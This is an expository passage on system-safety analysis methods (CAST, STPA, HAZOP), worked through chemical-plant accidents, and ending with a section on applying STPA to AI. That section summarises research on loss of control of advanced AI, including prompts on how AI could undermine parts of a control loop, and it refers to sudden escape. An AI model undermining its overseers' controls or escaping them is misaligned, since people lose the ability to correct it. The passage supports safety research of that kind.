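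Air traffic control is loosely coupled. It divides the airspace into sectors, limits the interactions between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" had cited it as evidence that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues answer that it is safe because its designers decoupled it, and acknowledge that this seems to support Perrow's view of what makes systems dangerous.

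Their reply shows that accidents are not inevitable where a safer design is available, but not that organisations will choose that design. Dulac and colleagues concede that people build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often offer more functions and greater efficiency. They believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but that engineers alone cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Their account of the space shuttle shows how hard the choice can be. NASA was under pressure to fly often to justify its budget. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components in the most critical category, and at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force that allowed flights despite unresolved problems.

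Moerdijk offers evidence for both sides. In Shell's first plant of this type there, the catalyst pellets were fully submerged in liquid, so they could not dry out. For the second, Shell chose a reactor that sprayed liquid over the pellets from above. Research had found the older type less effective than expected, and the newer one could run at much lower pressure and temperature, which made it safer in that respect. But it also introduced the danger of dry patches, which Shell recognised for other phases of operation but not for heating. A design without this hazard already existed, which fits Leveson's argument, but Shell gave it up partly for better performance, which fits Perrow's.

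Shell also missed a chance to reduce the coupling. One central pump served both reactors, which made the flows hard to keep stable. After the Nanhai incident, Shell's investigators recommended reassessing this arrangement, but apparently nobody did.

### Comparing CAST with other methods

Leveson reported in 2004 that her team's STAMP analyses were more complete than the official accident reports. She described these trials as informal, and the analysts had helped develop the model.

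The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised a broader comparison, in which volunteers applied different methods to past accidents. Six of the original 11 teams finished, and the Centre's summary of results lists 16 methods. Allford and Wood (2021), in *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise*, explain that the aim was to help investigators choose a method for their purpose, not to find a single best one.

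In one team's study of the Moerdijk accident, Leveson used CAST, while other members used AcciMap and Storybuilder, a database tool that traces the paths leading to an accident. Another member commented on STEP, a method for charting events in order, but did not analyse the accident in detail. In the team's notes, which the Joint Research Centre published, one member thought that the other methods' diagrams were easier to understand but that CAST could give a broader and more systemic analysis. The AcciMap analyst had mixed views of that method. Leveson wrote that, in dozens of evaluations, CAST had provided much more useful information than other methods, and two colleagues asked for proof.

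CAST takes considerable effort. Leveson's Moerdijk analysis runs to more than 70 pages, and she listed length as a disadvantage of the method. Some members of the US National Transportation Safety Board had criticised the number of recommendations in a CAST analysis of an airliner crash at San Francisco. Each member of the Moerdijk team used a different method, and Leveson had invented hers, so the exercise cannot separate the quality of a method from the skill of its user.

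Independent researchers have reached less favourable conclusions. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter applied STAMP, AcciMap and HFACS (a classification system for human and organisational factors) to an accident in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge, where six students and their teacher drowned on a guided walk. The results differed significantly, and the researchers recommended a modified AcciMap with a list of typical failures for the field being studied.

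A single case like this cannot show whether a method gives the same answer twice. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues compared CAST, AcciMap and a newer method called AcciNet, and found no significant overall difference in how consistently analysts reproduced their own earlier results. Their companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, tested the validity of the three methods' results and concluded that more research was needed before people could use them with confidence. An organisation therefore has better reason to choose between CAST and AcciMap by the time available and the questions it wants to answer than by expected accuracy.

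## STPA: finding unsafe control before an accident

An investigator who uses CAST knows which accident to explain. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the same accident model to a system that has not had an accident, so the analyst has to work out how control could fail. Engineers can begin before they have a detailed design, when changes cost less. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps:

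1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Find the loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

The English batch reactor is simple enough to take through all four steps. *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, by Leveson's co-author John Thomas, uses a reactor of this design as an exercise in which each valve is either open or closed.

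### From losses to a control structure

Thomas lists two losses, deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. The corresponding hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product. Leveson and Thomas separate losses from hazards because engineers can control only some of what leads to a loss. Engineers can prevent a release, for example, but cannot control whether the wind would carry the chemical toward a town.

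A hazard also has to describe the whole system. Low oil in a gearbox is only a possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who name particular components this early may overlook other causes. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the plant must not release the chemical."

In the control structure, operators tell the computer to start or stop the process, the computer opens and closes the water and catalyst valves, and information about the plant flows back up the structure. The analyst lists each controller's responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and the feedback that would provide that information. To match the cooling to the reaction, the reactor's computer would need measurements of the amount of catalyst added, the water flow rate and the reactor temperature. The operators would need to know that the computer stopped adjusting the water after an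 alarm. Drawing the structure can reveal that some of this feedback is missing.

### Water before catalyst

A command can be unsafe in four ways: a controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is hazardous, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong length of time. The table shows the contexts that Thomas identified for each valve command. X is a number of seconds that the engineers would have to determine.

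| Command | Unsafe if withheld when | Unsafe if given when | Unsafe timing | Unsafe duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water valve | Catalyst valve is open | – | More than X seconds after catalyst valve opens | Opening stops too soon while catalyst valve is open |
| Close water valve | – | Catalyst valve is open | Before catalyst valve closes | – |
| Open catalyst valve | – | Water valve is not open | More than X seconds before water valve opens | – |
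| Close catalyst valve | Water valve is closed | – | More than X seconds after water valve closes | Closing stops too soon while water valve is closed |

Reversing these entries gives rules for the computer. It must not open the catalyst valve unless the water valve is open, and it must not close the water valve before the catalyst valve closes.

The water valve must open before the catalyst valve because the program is instructed to freeze the controls after a fault. If the catalyst valve opens a few seconds earlier, the gap may normally be too short to matter, but a fault signal during it leaves the catalyst flowing without cooling until somebody intervenes. If the water valve opens first, a freeze can leave both valves closed, only the water valve open, or both open, none of which is unsafe according to the table.

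At the real reactor this order was not enough, because the water was already flowing but too slowly. The accident matches the entry for opening the water valve and stopping too soon. The handbook also tells analysts to check whether the amount in a command could be insufficient or excessive, which would lead them to the same problem.

A better rule would require enough water flow for the planned amount of catalyst before any catalyst goes in. It would also require that flow to continue for as long as the reaction produces heat, because closing the catalyst valve does not remove the catalyst already in the reactor. The computer would have broken this rule, since it added the catalyst before increasing the water. The freeze instruction then prolonged what would have been a brief shortage of cooling.

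Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command "provably complete". The claim applies to the columns of the table, but the analyst still has to think of the right contexts. The duration column is only for commands that continue over time, so an analyst who treated the water valve as a simple switch could have marked the crucial cell as not applicable.

An existing safeguard does not justify leaving out an entry either, because the safeguard may be insufficient. For example, the English reactor's relief valve did not prevent the release.

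### Finding the scenarios

The last step asks why each unsafe command might occur. For the shortage of cooling water, the scenarios could include these:

- **Unsafe instructions.** The program freezes the controls after any fault, even when it has just added catalyst.
- **Wrong beliefs.** A faulty sensor reports low oil, or the operators think the computer is still adjusting the water while they check the gearbox.
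- **A failed controller.** The computer loses power after adding the catalyst.
- **A command without effect.** The computer orders more water, but the valve sticks or the supply runs low.

Each scenario suggests a different remedy. Programmers could replace the freeze with an instruction to stop adding catalyst and increase the cooling. An independent device could keep the catalyst valve shut until a meter registered enough water, which would also help if the computer failed.

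Scenarios often combine several conditions. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft lands on a wet runway and its wheels skim over the water. The wheels turn too slowly for the braking computer to detect the landing, so the automatic brakes do not engage, even if no part is broken.

Building scenarios, the fourth step of STPA, depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) presents a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

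The reactor is a good exercise but poor evidence that engineers need STPA, because anyone who analyses it now knows how the accident happened. Kletz's 1981 advice, to ask what the computer would do after every possible deviation, could have exposed the same flaw.

### The fertiliser plant comparison

Kletz's advice resembles HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method common in the process industry. A HAZOP team works through a design and asks what would happen if flow, temperature, pressure or some other condition departed from its intended value. Leveson considers Kamran Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the most scientific comparison of HAZOP with STPA.

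Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team studied its carbon dioxide removal system and produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, interlocks and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The team had missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas whenever the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically.

A separate STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant opened. It identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and knew the plant less well. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but the HAZOP team had paid too little attention to missing or unsafe logic in the automation, conflicting commands, and operators' mistaken assumptions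 about what the automation would do.

The people reporting this result have a stake in STPA. Leveson invented the method, and her co-author Thomas appears to have co-written the study, although her reference list jumbles the names. The comparison also favored STPA. HAZOP had already missed a cause of the fire, so on that point the STPA team could only match it or do better. A fairer trial would include plants where HAZOP had caught a serious flaw, to test whether an STPA team would catch it too.

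Leveson and Thomas claimed in 2018 that in all the many evaluations of STPA against older methods, STPA had identified every scenario the older methods had, and more. Thomas's tutorial gives examples. Analysts who asked how each component of a device that measures blood gases could fail had found 75 causes of accidents. A master's student using STPA found 175 with less effort, and nine of the student's scenarios had led to a recall. In a blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute, only STPA identified what had caused a real accident.

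By 2026 Leveson was more cautious, at least about comparing STPA with HAZOP. She wrote that very few scientific comparisons existed, and that many published ones used simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams. Inexperienced teams would make STPA look worse, so the published results could understate its value as well as exaggerate it.

### Do analysts get the same answer twice?

A longer list of causes is useful only if the added causes are real. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested this independently of STPA's developers in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*. They examined whether analysts reproduced their own earlier results and how well those results agreed with a reference standard, using signal detection theory to distinguish correct identifications from misses and false alarms.

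Hulme and colleagues compared STPA with two other systems-based methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate and did not differ significantly from those of the other two. The team still saw merit in all three methods, provided that researchers improved them.

Hulme and colleagues did not test HAZOP, so their findings do not contradict the fertiliser study. But if analysts get noticeably different results when they repeat their own work, one team's success at one plant is weak evidence of what the next team will find. An organisation that relies on STPA for a dangerous system would be wise to have a second team repeat at least part of the analysis.

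### The dispute over probabilities

An STPA analysis does not estimate how likely each scenario is. This is a problem for a company that has found 175 possible causes and cannot deal with all of them at once. Analysts can rank scenarios by the importance of the losses they lead to, but then an unlikely scenario that ends in disaster ranks as high as a likely one.

In *Uncertainty treatment in risk analysis of complex systems*, Bjerga, Aven and Zio (2016) considered how well STAMP and STPA deal with uncertainty. They concluded that the approach can reduce surprises by improving people's understanding of a system, but that decisions about risk also require other methods.

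In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson argues that nobody can predict likelihood accurately. Past records are a poor guide when designs, software and ways of using equipment keep changing. Her main example is the official risk assessment of an upgraded US Army Black Hawk helicopter. The assessors rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable. The only protections they considered were backup hardware, which does not correct design errors, and rigorous software development, which does not correct wrong requirements. STPA analysts found realistic scenarios leading to every failure that the assessors had dismissed as improbable.

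Leveson also describes a new naval vessel that entered service after those responsible had ignored an STPA of its positioning system. Within two months, the vessel collided with a nuclear submarine. She writes that the scenario "sounds like" one the analysts had identified, which is a loose match. She calls her evidence from defence projects anecdotal, and it does not show how many predicted scenarios never occurred.

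In keeping with her definition of risk, Leveson proposes that assessors rate the controls against a hazard rather than estimate the hazard's likelihood. At the reactor, a device that physically blocked the catalyst until enough water was flowing would presumably rate higher than an instruction to watch the temperature. Assessors can do this early in a design, but the ratings depend on judgement, so two assessors could disagree.

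Leveson's criticism is strongest for software and human decisions. Engineers may have thousands of test results for a standard relief valve, and ignoring them would be wasteful. Leveson suggests that STPA scenarios could improve estimates of likelihood, which is close to Bjerga and colleagues' advice to combine methods.

### Applying STPA to AI

STPA is a natural candidate for studying AI because it covers unsafe interactions, and an AI system can cause harm even when it works exactly as its developers trained it to. In 2022, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology adapted system safety to AI, with analysts studying an algorithm together with the people, organisations and rules around it. His work was conceptual, and later researchers have applied it in different ways.

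*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) addresses the fear that people will lose control of advanced AI. It cites Simon Mylius's 2025 study among works arguing that complex AI systems need methods such as STPA that go beyond traditional component-failure analysis.

"Loss of control" often refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In STAMP, it applies whenever a controller no longer keeps a system within its safety constraints, as happened at the English reactor. This broader meaning lets Barrett and colleagues study gradual deterioration as well as sudden escape, but it also covers much less alarming events.

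They model a simple control loop during operation and provide prompts about how AI could undermine each part of it. Their worked example is a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They define its losses and hazards, draw its control structure, and derive scenarios involving the controller, actuator, sensor and controlled process. The example shows how to use the prompts but does not test whether they help analysts find more problems.

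Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully covered systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves, or controllers that combine people and AI. The first gap is serious because poor coordination between controllers is one of Leveson's main explanations for accidents. The framework also does not address how to align an AI system's goals with human intentions, or whether anyone should build more capable systems. Barrett and colleagues regard its use on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as an open question, for which there is no evidence yet.

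In *Unsafe at any AUC* (July 2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues object to treating hypothetical future AI as a disaster in itself, because they think this draws attention away from organisations that use AI today. The article uses past disasters to classify organisational problems that also occur in AI development, such as poor perception of risk and harmful incentives, but it does not model a particular system.

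One of their examples is a model that helped American healthcare providers choose patients for additional care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need. Black patients had lower costs than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately the model predicted costs would not have exposed this problem, because the error was in the choice of what to predict.

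Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind major disasters were usually well known, and that organisations failed to act on them. If they are right, a better method of finding hazards would often not have prevented the disaster, as the ignored analysis of the naval vessel also suggests. Moerdijk is a counterexample, because Shell's engineers believed that the dangerous reaction could not happen. Kroll and colleagues say that their classification is not exhaustive, and they illustrate it with selected cases instead of testing it. They do not show how often the same problems occur in organisations that avoid disaster.

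In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (August 2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues used STPA to analyze Avola, a tool that already helps caseworkers in a Dutch municipality decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, so it is much simpler than the systems that worry Barrett and colleagues. The municipality describes Avola in a public register of algorithms, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the surrounding system people could reconstruct from that entry.

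Eight people took part in interviews, surveys and mapping workshops. They came from the municipality, civil society organisations and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and local government. The researchers used the resulting maps in their STPA and identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including denial of benefits, deteriorating system performance, and citizens' inability to contest wrong decisions.

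De Troya and colleagues emphasise that choosing what to put on such a map is partly political. The same is true of the first step of STPA, in which stakeholders choose the losses to prevent. A municipality might concentrate on incorrect payments, while an ombudsman might worry more about people who lose benefits and cannot appeal. The researchers were mainly interested in the register, so they did not include Avola's developers, and they relied on ombudsmen and civil society groups to represent applicants' interests. The workshops and the STPA analysis formed a single process, so the study cannot show which hazards the participants would have identified without STPA.
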